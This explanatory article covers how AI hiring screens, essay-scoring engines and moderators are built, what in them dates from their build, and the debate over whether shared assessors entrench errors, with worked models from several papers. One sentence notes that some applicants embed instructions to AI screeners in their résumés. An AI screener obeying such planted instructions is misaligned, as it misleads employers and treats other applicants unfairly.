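# AI assessment of people and the entrenchment of past consensus

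## How AI systems score people, and what in them is fixed at a date

AI assessment of people means using artificial intelligence to give people or their work a score or label that an institution then acts on. Employers use it to sort job applications, schools and examination boards use it to mark written answers, and online platforms use it to decide which posts stay up. An "AI assessor" is any hiring screen, grader or moderator whose output decides, or helps decide, what happens to somebody.

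Developers build each AI assessor from the text, examples and judgements that exist at the time. Critics fear that these assessors hold everyone to a past consensus, and in many institutions at once. Defenders reply that a common standard, even a slightly outdated one, treats people better than thousands of tired recruiters and markers who each apply their own. How much the build date matters depends largely on which parts of an assessor are fixed then and how easily they can be replaced.

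### One score, from training text to rejection email

A large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, might screen a job application. It produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The developer trains it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The collection contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The model's parametric knowledge is what the weights retain from the collection, as opposed to what somebody gives the model to read later.

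A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer tunes it. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Another model may do some of the marking, using written principles. The developer then changes the weights to make the preferred sort of answer more likely. The resulting preferences are the model's tuned values. They cover politeness and helpfulness, but also what counts as a good argument, a professional manner or an offensive remark, and an assessor's work consists largely of such judgements.

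The employer then supplies a job posting, a list of requirements and scoring instructions, which go into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the résumé. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models as applicant screeners, an employer would expect the screener to interpret the evidence of qualifications while the organisation keeps control of the rules and of who may grant exceptions. Some applicants have tried to subvert this arrangement by embedding instructions to AI screeners in their résumés.

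But a job posting that requires "leadership experience" may not specify whether running a volunteer fire brigade counts, so the score depends on how the model interprets the phrase. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) examines the implicit weights behind such interpretations, using freelancer profiles and project descriptions from a large European marketplace. It adapts experiments that labour economists use to study how human recruiters choose, replacing the recruiter with a language model to find which parts of a profile the model emphasises, plays down or overlooks.

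AI scoring systems output a number or a word. Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers in many industries, offers a tool called Candidate Skills Match that extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted this description from Workday in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), in a lawsuit over alleged age discrimination. Employers can switch the tool off. Workday denies that it recommends or screens out anybody. The judge found this hard to reconcile with the company's account of the tool, but the ruling decided only whether the case could proceed on behalf of a group.

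A person or a setting in the system must still turn the label into an action. An employer might interview the "strong" applicants, consider the "good" ones if time allows, and reject the rest. The cutoff for getting an interview is the threshold. Two applicants whose résumés differ by a phrase can fall on opposite sides of it, so only one is interviewed.

### Purpose-built scorers and general models

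Language models have only recently been used for this work. Examination boards have used essay-scoring engines for years, and platforms have long used trained classifiers, which learn from labelled posts to sort new ones into categories such as spam or harassment. Each of these purpose-built scorers does one task and learns it from examples of people doing it.

Texas uses an unusually well-documented automated engine to score written answers in STAAR, the state's standardised school tests. The Texas Education Agency describes the process in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Students first answer new questions in a field test that does not affect their results. Human scorers mark a selection of the answers against a rubric, and educators meet to choose sample answers for each score point and agree on their scores, which fixes the boundaries between score points. The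 engine then trains on field-test answers and their human scores. According to the Texas Tribune (2024), the training sample was 3,000 answers, each of which went through two rounds of human scoring.

Before the engine goes live, the Texas Education Agency tests it on answers the engine has not processed. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must have a similar spread. In the live test, the engine scores every English-language answer first. Trained people then rescore at least a quarter of these, mainly as a running check, and their scores replace the engine's. People score all the Spanish answers. The agency also sends people the answers on which the engine has low confidence, often those on the border between two score points. Since December 2025, it has automatically rescored long answers in the reading tests when a student is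 within one point of the next performance level.

So the engine succeeds to the degree that it reproduces the judgement of a particular group of Texan educators in a particular year. It flags answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with that of its training answers, and these too go to a human. This is a crude way to detect new ideas, since it would miss an original thought in ordinary words, but a general model has no such check unless somebody adds one.

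A general model can be used as a judge without a field test. A teacher pastes in an essay and a rubric and asks for a mark. The News-Journal article *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes Andrew Ho, a Harvard education professor who advises Texas on its testing, as saying that the phrase "AI scoring" makes the public imagine people "casually throwing student responses into ChatGPT". Ho is right that Texas does not do this. The state uses a narrow engine, and officials have compared it with human markers on the same question that it scores. A general model will mark any response, even on a rubric written that morning, and its parametric knowledge and tuned values influence the mark whether or not the teacher wants them to.

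### What can go out of date

An assessor can be stale in four places, and the repairs differ.

| What goes stale | Where it sits | What refreshes it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The model's weights | Web search or documents in the prompt, for the facts they happen to cover; otherwise a new model |
| Tuned values | The model's weights | New tuning, which in practice means a new model version; a prompt helps in part |
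| The written rubric or policy | A document from the employer, school or platform | A new prompt, for a general model; new labelled examples and retraining, for a purpose-built scorer |
| Examples of past success | The training data of a purpose-built scorer, or sample cases in a prompt | New examples, plus retraining where the scorer learned from the old ones |

Facts are only partly an easy case. An AI assessor can search the web for what happened after its training cutoff, but if its weights contain a superseded answer, nothing obvious prompts it to search.

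The age of those facts is also hard to establish. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated cutoffs for individual sources within the training text, such as Wikipedia, and found that for many models the effective date differed drastically from the one the developer reported. Web crawls from a given month contain much older material, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss near-copies, so old versions of a page accumulate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the dates at which a model's knowledge of events falls off. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and gave its cutoff as January 2025. The benchmark detected two breaks, at February 2023 and December 2024, which suggests that coverage thinned well before it ended. The model's own answer about its cutoff was April 2024, so an employer cannot rely on asking a screening model how old its knowledge is.

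Tuned values are harder to change. A prompt can push against them ("do not mark down informal English"), but only against preferences that somebody has noticed. Tuning can also understate disagreement among raters. In the usual model of preference data, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is a score that the developer fits to the raters' choices and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If 60% of raters prefer A, then r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then adjusts the model to earn a high r, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The optimum multiplies the model's original odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A 60–40 split among raters can thus become a nearly uniform preference in the tuned model. Real training stops short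 of the optimum, and developers choose different values of β, but the effect should still favour whatever the majority of raters thought at the time.

General models have an advantage in applying a written rubric, because a platform that changes its policy can put the new text in the prompt the same day. A trained classifier has learned the old policy from thousands of labelled examples, so the platform has to relabel them and retrain the classifier before the change takes effect.

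The most direct way to build the past into an assessor is to train it on examples of past success. A hiring tool trained on a company's existing employees will favour applicants who resemble them, even if the company now wants somebody different. The plaintiff in the Workday case alleges that one assessment product, which involves the testing firm pymetrics, was trained only on current employees; Workday told the court that the product merely connects employers to other companies' AI features. Fixing such a tool requires new examples, rather than a search or a different prompt, and somebody has to decide what success now looks like in order to choose them.

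Replacing the whole model updates its facts and its tuned values at the same time, but the new version may also score the same work differently for reasons nobody intended.

### Contested and evolving questions

A fixed standard can also go wrong for reasons other than age. A question is contested if informed people disagree about it now, and evolving if its accepted answer changes over time.

Some questions that come up in assessing people are contested, and others have evolved, meaning that the accepted answer has changed. In a classroom, a history student who argues that Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombings is taking a side in a contested question, since historians still disagree about it. A science student who wrote that the solar system has nine planets was right until August 2006, when astronomers reclassified Pluto. In hiring, recruiters disagree about whether a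 five-year career gap should count against an applicant. They agree about the value of expertise in Adobe Flash, a tool for animated web pages, but their answer has changed: it helped a web developer find work in 2008 and was of little use by 2021. In moderation, people disagree about whether a savage cartoon of a religious figure is satire or abuse, while the word "queer" changed over some decades from a slur to a name that many people choose for themselves.

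Newer data helps with Pluto's status but not with the atomic bombings, where a grader with yesterday's cutoff can still be wrong to mark one side down. Many questions are of both kinds, because an accepted answer usually changes after a period of dispute. An assessor with a cutoff early in that period may treat as settled an answer that was about to lose general acceptance.

### How widely institutions use AI assessors

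Moderation is the most automated of the three fields, and its statistics are the most confusing. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in six months, with 43% of decisions fully automated. The blogger Maynard examined the database and found that Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, almost all of them about product listings rather than speech.

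*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) narrowed the count to the eight largest social media platforms, which filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. TikTok decided 91% of its cases by fully automated means. X reported almost no automation, yet it also reported acting on nearly everything the day it appeared, which the researchers call implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. TikTok's figure is the most reliable because its two sets of filings roughly agree on it, but "automated" can include simple matching against known files as well as systems that assess what a post means.

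Few teachers use AI for grading. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 545 American schoolteachers in April and May, found that 62% had used AI for their work and 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, which uses 2024 data from lower secondary teachers in dozens of school systems, found a similar share. About one in three had used AI, and 26% of those had used it to assess or grade work.

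Computers score roughly three-quarters of the written answers on Texas's state tests, according to the News-Journal. The state began using its scoring engine in December 2023, The Texas Tribune reported. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the year after. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, an undated fact sheet from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional education service centres, counts at least 21 states that use automated engines in their annual assessments. It also lists the GRE, GMAT and TOEFL, which universities use in admissions, among the tests that have them. In the United States, at least, a student is therefore more likely to have work scored by a purpose-built engine in an important examination than by a chatbot in an ordinary class.

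For hiring, the Council of Europe's *Key AI use cases* lists CV screening, candidate scoring, predictive assessments and first interviews by chatbot or automated video. In December 2025, SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 people in the field. Of these, 39% had AI somewhere in their human-resources function (60% in the largest organisations), and 27% had it in recruiting. At most 27% therefore used it to assess candidates, since the recruiting figure also includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements.

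Surveys of employers also don't measure how many applicants pass through a single supplier. Workday stated in court filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period covered by an AI bias lawsuit against it (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Employers can turn the AI features off, so an unknown share of those applications involved no AI.

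A monoculture here means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar assessors, while in a polyculture different decision-makers rely on different ones. One cannot tell from the software's brand which of the two an applicant faces, because two Workday customers may have different features switched on, and two employers with rival products may both be sending résumés to the same underlying language model.

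## The case that shared AI assessors entrench errors and past consensus

If many employers rely on the same model, they share its mistakes. The best-known account of why this matters is *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman. They begin by conceding that the same mistake at a single employer would usually not wrong anyone.

### An arbitrary rule at one firm and at every firm

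Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman call such a rule arbitrary because shoelaces do not predict good work, so the rule serves the employer's aims badly. But an applicant who objects on that ground is in effect claiming that the employer owes it to applicants to pursue its own profits more efficiently, and it is hard to see where such a duty would come from. An employer that rejects people for their race does wrong them, but the wrong is discrimination, which can be profitable. An applicant rejected for wearing the wrong shoelaces is merely unlucky and can apply to another employer.

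Machine learning produces shoelace rules easily, because a classifier can learn an accident of its training examples instead of what its developers intended. Creel and Hellman mention an image classifier that told wolves from dogs largely by the snow in the background. They also describe a system for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to detect the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. In their hiring example, the few Williams College graduates in the training data all happened to be terrible employees, so a screener trained on that data might reject every later applicant from Williams. Those applicants can apply elsewhere if only one firm uses the screener, but they have few other places to apply if nearly every firm does.

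Creel and Hellman call a system with this reach an algorithmic leviathan. It can shut a person out of a large part of working life, and they think exclusion on that scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it does not even help the employers. Even a rule that does help them may not be justified if the exclusion is severe. Fairness audits may not reveal the problem, because a screener can have the same error rate for every race and sex and still misjudge the same person at every firm.

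This has apparently happened to real people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell the writer Cathy O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed again and again. Behm eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. They also report a later argument of Creel's, that people in this position could reasonably reject the whole arrangement, provided that some cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion and not just move it to others. (Hedden and Raghavan themselves think that the exclusion argument fails, chiefly because the number of jobs stays the same.)

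Creel and Hellman propose that employers choose at random among classifiers instead of all using the same one. Machine-learning problems often have several solutions that are about equally accurate overall but fail on different people. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One classifier finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice, so each sorts 999 people correctly. If every employer uses the classifier that misses Juan, he never gets an interview. If every employer instead picks one of the two classifiers at random for each decision, Juan's chance of being rejected by ten employers in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the employers lose no accuracy.

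### Rival products with common parts

Employers that use different AI products can still make the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if different AI systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will get bad outcomes from all of them. Many employers already shared a vendor when the paper came out. The interview company HireVue had about 700 corporate customers in 2021, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100.

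Human recruiters also partly agree, because firms want similar things and recruiters have similar prejudices, but their agreement is imperfect. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of large American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met prejudice at one company had a fair chance of facing less at another.

To test the hypothesis one has to separate shared mistakes from bad luck. Systemic rejection means that one person gets a rejection everywhere he or she applies, and some of it would happen even if every employer decided separately. The rate at which it would happen then is the independence baseline, which one finds by multiplying the employers' rejection rates. Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate by this baseline:

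H = (share of people who fail everywhere) / (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate k)

If two employers each reject half of their applicants, the baseline for rejection by both is 25%. If 40% of applicants are actually rejected by both, H = 1.6. The gap can grow very large with more employers. If ten firms each interview a quarter of the applicants and choose independently, 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of applicants get no interview. If all ten use the same ranking, 75% get none. Real tools fall somewhere between. In a simulation of firms that rank résumés with language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that exclusion rose only a little when the firms used different models from one company, and far more when they all used a single model.

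The 2022 experiments support the hypothesis for shared data. Bommasani and colleagues trained several models on American census records to predict people's employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance coverage. In one condition the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other from separate samples of the same survey. With some exceptions, models trained on the same records were wrong about the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, both here and on German credit records. The error rates in the two conditions were almost identical, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed a difference. The overlap was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss most of it.

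The results for shared underlying models were mixed. When the task was to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, systems built on one general image model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The results on text fitted better, as the systems that left the shared model unchanged had the most failures in common. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that a general model's much broader training data protects it from the quirks of a small data set. If so, employers who share a large language model might have fewer mistakes in common than employers who train small classifiers on the same few records. This is a real weakness in the critics' case, because language models are what hiring tools are now most likely to share.

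Bommasani and colleagues draw on two philosophers to explain why this matters morally. They take from Joseph Raz the idea that autonomy requires a sufficient range of options, so losing one job does a person no great harm, but losing access to all jobs does. They also use Elizabeth Anderson's idea that a ranking may be acceptable within one company but not across a whole sector, where it makes some people permanent inferiors.

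### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Shared algorithms can hurt employers as well as applicants, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces and nothing unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model of two firms that each want to hire one person.

1. The candidates have a true order of merit, which neither firm can observe.
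2. Each firm obtains a ranking that contains random errors. It can ask its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of those at the other firm, or it can use an algorithm that gives both firms the identical ranking. The algorithm is the more accurate of the two methods.
3. Chance decides which firm hires first. That firm takes the top candidate on its list, and the other firm then takes the highest candidate still available on its own list.

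Suppose Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 1 and Cleo 0. The errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and a higher φ means greater accuracy. Let φ be 2 for each firm's recruiter and 2.2 for the algorithm.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Recruiter | Algorithm |
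|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0 | 8/21 (38.1%) | 41.4% |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 1 | 4/21 (19.0%) | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 1 | 4/21 (19.0%) | 18.8% |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 2 | 2/21 (9.5%) | 8.6% |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 2 | 2/21 (9.5%) | 8.6% |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 3 | 1/21 (4.8%) | 3.9% |

The algorithm puts Ana first 60.2% of the time and a recruiter does so 57.1% of the time, so a firm with no competitor should use the algorithm.

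If both firms use it, they hire the top two people on a single list, and whoever is last stays unemployed. Cleo is last with probability 0.6020, Ben with probability 0.2736 and Ana with probability 0.1244. The expected value of the two hires together is

0.6020 × 11 + 0.2736 × 10 + 0.1244 × 1 ≈ 9.48.

If both firms rely on recruiters, Ana stays unemployed only when two separate people underrate her. Either one firm takes Ben and the other prefers Cleo to Ana, or one takes Cleo and the other prefers Ben to Ana. The probability is 2/7 × 5/21 + 1/7 × 1/3 = 17/147, or 0.1156. The same method gives 0.2857 for Ben and 0.5986 for Cleo, and the expected value of the two hires is

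0.5986 × 11 + 0.2857 × 10 + 0.1156 × 1 ≈ 9.56.

So the less accurate recruiters produce the better pair of hires. The algorithm finds both of the best candidates slightly more often, but when it ranks Ana last, neither firm reconsiders her.

One might expect the firms to notice and keep their recruiters. This is what one firm can expect to gain from its hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second:

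| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its recruiter** | 4.78 | 4.68 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 4.99 | 4.74 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 4.74 when it could have had 4.78. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

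Their theorem generalises the example. However accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally choose, even though both would hire better people without it. The theorem places two conditions on the errors in the rankings. When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's top candidate must still be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also get a better candidate, on average, when its rival has used the less accurate method.

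The proof starts with a firm whose rival already uses the algorithm. The firm would prefer its own recruiter if the algorithm were no more accurate, because the recruiter's opinion is independent, and would prefer the algorithm if it were nearly perfect. At some point in between, the firm does equally well with either. But it would do better with a recruiter if its rival also used one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than at that point, both firms strictly prefer it, yet both do worse than if they had both used recruiters.

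The loss in the worked case is under 1%, and the trap exists only while the algorithm puts Ana first between about 59% and 61% of the time. Above that range the firms hire better people by sharing, and below it they would not both switch. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, with a different kind of error, in which the loss is about 4%. They also show that sharing makes no difference under one common ranking model (Plackett–Luce), and that with some kinds of error and 15 candidates a firm can even do better by using its rival's list. The theorem therefore shows that the harm can occur among sensible employers, but not how common it is.

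Still, it gives the critics an explanation for how a shared error could last. In the table, a firm's figure drops from 4.74 to 4.68 if it goes back to its recruiter and the other firm doesn't, so neither has a reason to go first.

### Norms fixed at a date

The argument about sameness does not depend on when the algorithm was built. The argument about time comes from other researchers, who were writing about language models in general rather than hiring or grading.

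*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers mostly at DeepMind, describes a risk called value lock-in. A model trained on people's writing reproduces the norms in it, even after those people have changed their minds. For example, writers once referred to an unnamed doctor as "he" by default and now often write "she" or "they". A model trained before that change would keep writing "he", and if enough people read and used its output, the change might slow down.

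Weidinger and colleagues also suggest how a model can make a dominant view look more widespread than it was. Developers often set a model to output the most probable next word every time. As with tuning, a modest majority among writers can then become near-unanimity in the model's output. People who read that output may adopt the majority's wording, their writing becomes training text for later models, and the majority grows with each round. The AI researcher Tianyi Qiu and colleagues have since modelled this kind of loop formally.

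*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) calls the problem "value-lock" and focuses mainly on social movements, which try to change the words people use. Its example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote or revised articles about earlier incidents. A model trained before that work would have an older account of past events and no account of recent ones. Newer training data would not fully solve the problem, because journalists ignore many peaceful protests and report violent ones. A movement without much favourable coverage may therefore leave little trace in the training data of any year.

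The leading developers now release new models several times a year, which undercuts one premise of the 2021 argument. Bender and Gebru thought that retraining large models often enough to follow changes in language was probably too expensive even for large companies. Developers can also tune away an outdated norm if they notice it. The argument still has some force because institutions may keep using an old version, and the tuning itself goes out of date.

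On this argument, a person judged by an AI assessor can lose marks, a job or a post for being ahead of the training data. Creel and Hellman's definition of arbitrariness fits such cases well. A screener that rewards expertise in Adobe Flash once served employers' aims but no longer does, so it is now as arbitrary as a rule about shoelaces.

Critics often treat the sameness and age of AI graders as one problem, but either can occur without the other. If a hundred school districts use one grader that was updated last week, its facts are current, but a student whose unusual style it misreads would get the same low mark in every district, and another update would not help. If five examination boards use unrelated graders that were all built in 2019, their ordinary mistakes would fall on different students. But all five may mark down an answer that became correct in 2023, in which case a student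 who gave that answer would gain nothing from a choice of graders.

Using different graders normally protects against shared errors, but it can also fail to do so when all the graders are out of date. If each of the five graders wrongly fails 10% of good answers, and their errors are independent, all five will fail the same good answer once in 100,000 times. But if an answer became accepted only after all five were built, they have a common reason to fail it. A student could then meet the same obsolete standard at every board, even though each had bought a different product.

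### Claims that the case depends on

The claim that shared AI assessors *entrench* errors and past consensus is stronger than the claim that they make errors or are somewhat out of date. It depends on several further claims, each of which researchers can test.

- Institutions that share an assessor reject the same people more often than the independence baseline predicts, and by a wider margin than human recruiters do. This requires records that follow the same applicants across employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, carried out the first such test on real hiring decisions: of people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance predicts.
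- Many of those people were suitable. If every law firm's screener rejects somebody who never passed the bar exam, the screeners are working properly. To tell the difference, a researcher needs some measure of quality that does not come from the assessor.
- An assessor's age affects its scores, and not just its general knowledge. One can give a grader correct answers that are newer than its training data, or give a moderator words that have changed their meaning, and see whether the scores suffer. The test should include cases in which the institution has put the current facts or policy in the prompt, since a careful institution would do that.
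- People adapt to the assessor. If students and applicants start writing what it rewards, the old standard spreads into new text and from there into new models. If they do not, an outdated norm may last only until the next version.
- New versions repeat the mistakes of old ones. This is easy to check by scoring the same work with successive models. If each version misjudged different people, then regular replacement would work like a slow form of Creel and Hellman's randomisation, and somebody whom this year's model rejects everywhere could expect better luck next year.
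- Appeals do not repair the damage. A researcher could send human reviewers a set of decisions that are known to be wrong, together with the assessor's scores, and count how many the reviewers reverse.

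## The case that one consistent standard is better than many inconsistent ones

Hedden and Raghavan accept that firms with a shared algorithm make the same mistakes, but they deny that this leaves more people out of work. Raghavan is a slightly surprising defender of monoculture, because he and Jon Kleinberg proved in 2021 that sensible firms can hire worse people by sharing an algorithm. In the newer paper, he and Hedden keep that result and mainly dispute the claim that sharing an algorithm shuts applicants out.

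### The number of jobs stays the same

Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs at 90 firms, and every firm uses the same ranking. The first firm to hire takes the person at the top. The next takes the runner-up, whom the first firm turned down, and so on until all the jobs are filled and ten people are left without one. If each firm had made its own ranking, ten people would still be left without a job.

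Hedden and Raghavan think that many algorithms seem to get more people hired than one does because we imagine that a firm hires everybody who scores above a fixed mark. More people would then clear the mark somewhere and find work, but only because this assumption adds jobs. They allow that firms sharing one ranking might all compete for the same few people, so that some hiring searches fail.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

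- If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C comes last in two of them, and so misses out in a third of cases.
- If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out when Firm 1 puts somebody else first, as four of its six rankings do, and Firm 2 then places C below the other remaining candidate, as three of its six do. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 pairs out of 36, which is again a third.

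The same count works for A and B.

This arithmetic is right about jobs, but Creel's objection is about screening, where one person can get an interview at every firm while another gets none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They grant that an interview gives practice and encouragement, but think it is worth little if no job follows.

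That seems too quick, because an interviewer can also correct the screener. If a shared screener wrongly rejects someone, that person may never meet the interviewer who would have noticed the mistake. The same number of people end up employed, but they may be the wrong people. Hedden and Raghavan set this aside by studying fully automated hiring, reasoning that if the extreme case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. That inference is shaky here, because only the milder cases have an interviewer whom the screener can prevent from seeing a good candidate.

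### Groups, and the same people every year

Critics also fear that a shared algorithm will exclude a whole group. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, one shared algorithm is more likely to be biased against older applicants than 90 separate algorithms are to all have that bias. But separate algorithms can also leave someone without a job, even someone they all rank highly. If each algorithm had a different favourite, all 90 could rank the same person second and that person could still get no job.

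Whether sharing one algorithm or using a mixture is riskier for a group depends on what one knows about the algorithms. If one knows nothing, every set of ten losers is equally likely under both systems. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a group. If no algorithm does that, sharing one cannot exclude a group, but a mixture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others.

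In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open language models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They varied the name and graduation date of one applicant in each pair to signal race, sex and age. All ten models picked applicants over 45 less often than those under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. In 20.1% of cases with an older applicant, at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival, compared with 14.5% of cases with a younger one.

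So complete ignorance is the wrong assumption for these models. But ten different models had the same bias, which weakens the hope that variety will protect older applicants. The result also doesn't refute the argument about jobs, because Bone and colleagues counted lost pairings and did not follow those who lost to other vacancies.

One clear advantage of a single algorithm is that its biases are easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan note that under monoculture the outcome follows directly from one ranking, while under polyculture it depends on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire. One could add that repairing a shared algorithm or updating an outdated standard affects every applicant at once. These advantages only help if somebody with access to the algorithm looks for problems. Kyle Behm had to find out for himself that the firms rejecting him shared a test.

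Behm's case also suggests that a shared algorithm might leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can be surprisingly unresponsive. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top candidate, so A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again. With a shared ranking, a reversal would have moved the lowest-ranked candidate to the top.

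The example proves that this can happen, not that it often does. B is everybody's second choice, which is unusual for someone who is unemployed. If a screener marks people down for something lasting, such as a health condition, new qualifications may not raise their scores enough, and under monoculture no other employer will assess them differently. Hedden and Raghavan also reject the idea that fairness requires giving everyone some chance, as a lottery would, because applicants differ in merit.

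### Peng and Garg's model of a large job market

The claim that the number of jobless people stays constant comes from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market with many firms and many applicants.

1. Each applicant has a true value v, and all firms want applicants with high values.
2. No firm can observe v. A firm has only an estimate, v + X, where X is a random error. Under monoculture all firms have the same estimate of a given applicant. Under polyculture each firm's estimate has its own independent error.
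3. Each firm makes an offer to everybody whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles where acceptances exactly fill the jobs. The result is a stable matching, which means that no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

Under monoculture, firms share one algorithm, so an applicant gets a job if a single estimate clears the cutoff. Under polyculture, only the highest of many estimates has to clear it. Because applicants have more chances under polyculture, the cutoff has to be higher, or firms would hire more people than they have room for. A shared algorithm therefore does not increase the number of applicants left without a job.

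One setting that Peng and Garg simulate can be worked out by hand. It has 25 firms and half as many jobs as applicants. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors between −0.5 and 0.5. If the firms share one estimate, the cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant with true value v has a probability v of getting a job. If each firm makes its own separate estimate, the cutoff rises to about 0.96, and the probability is 1 − (1.46 − v)²⁵ for applicants with v above 0.46 and zero for everyone else.

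| Applicant's true value | Chance of a job, one shared estimate | Chance of a job, 25 separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Half the applicants are hired in each column, but not the same half. The average value of those hired is 0.67 with the shared estimate and 0.749 with separate ones, while perfect information would give 0.75. So 25 firms that each judge badly but independently make nearly the best possible hires as a group. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm is, provided that very large errors are rare enough.

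Under monoculture, a tenth of the applicants with a value of 0.9 go without work for no good reason, which is a serious drawback. But under polyculture, in the worked case, none of the bottom 46% get work, though many of them would have had a fair chance with a cruder shared estimate. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point about inequality, that the better a system is at identifying merit, the more consistently it rejects the same people.

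Applicants who get jobs are also happier with them under monoculture, because anyone who clears the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favourite. If applicants' preferences are random, everyone hired in the worked case gets their first choice under monoculture, compared with 29% under polyculture. Extra applications don't help under monoculture, whereas under polyculture each one is another chance of an offer. Peng and Garg consider this an equity problem for polyculture, because not everyone can afford to send many applications. Among Americans applying to college through the Common App in 2021–22, those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

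*Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) showed that the result about hiring the best reverses when firms' errors are long-tailed, meaning that enormous misjudgements are not especially rare. Under polyculture, the single most favourable opinion gets a candidate hired. If opinions are occasionally absurd, the most favourable one is almost no evidence of merit, and a large market hires at random. Neither paper measures which sort of error recruiters make. A recruiter who slightly overrates candidates from good universities fits the optimistic case, while one who vastly overrates a candidate because of a shared hobby may fit the long-tailed case.

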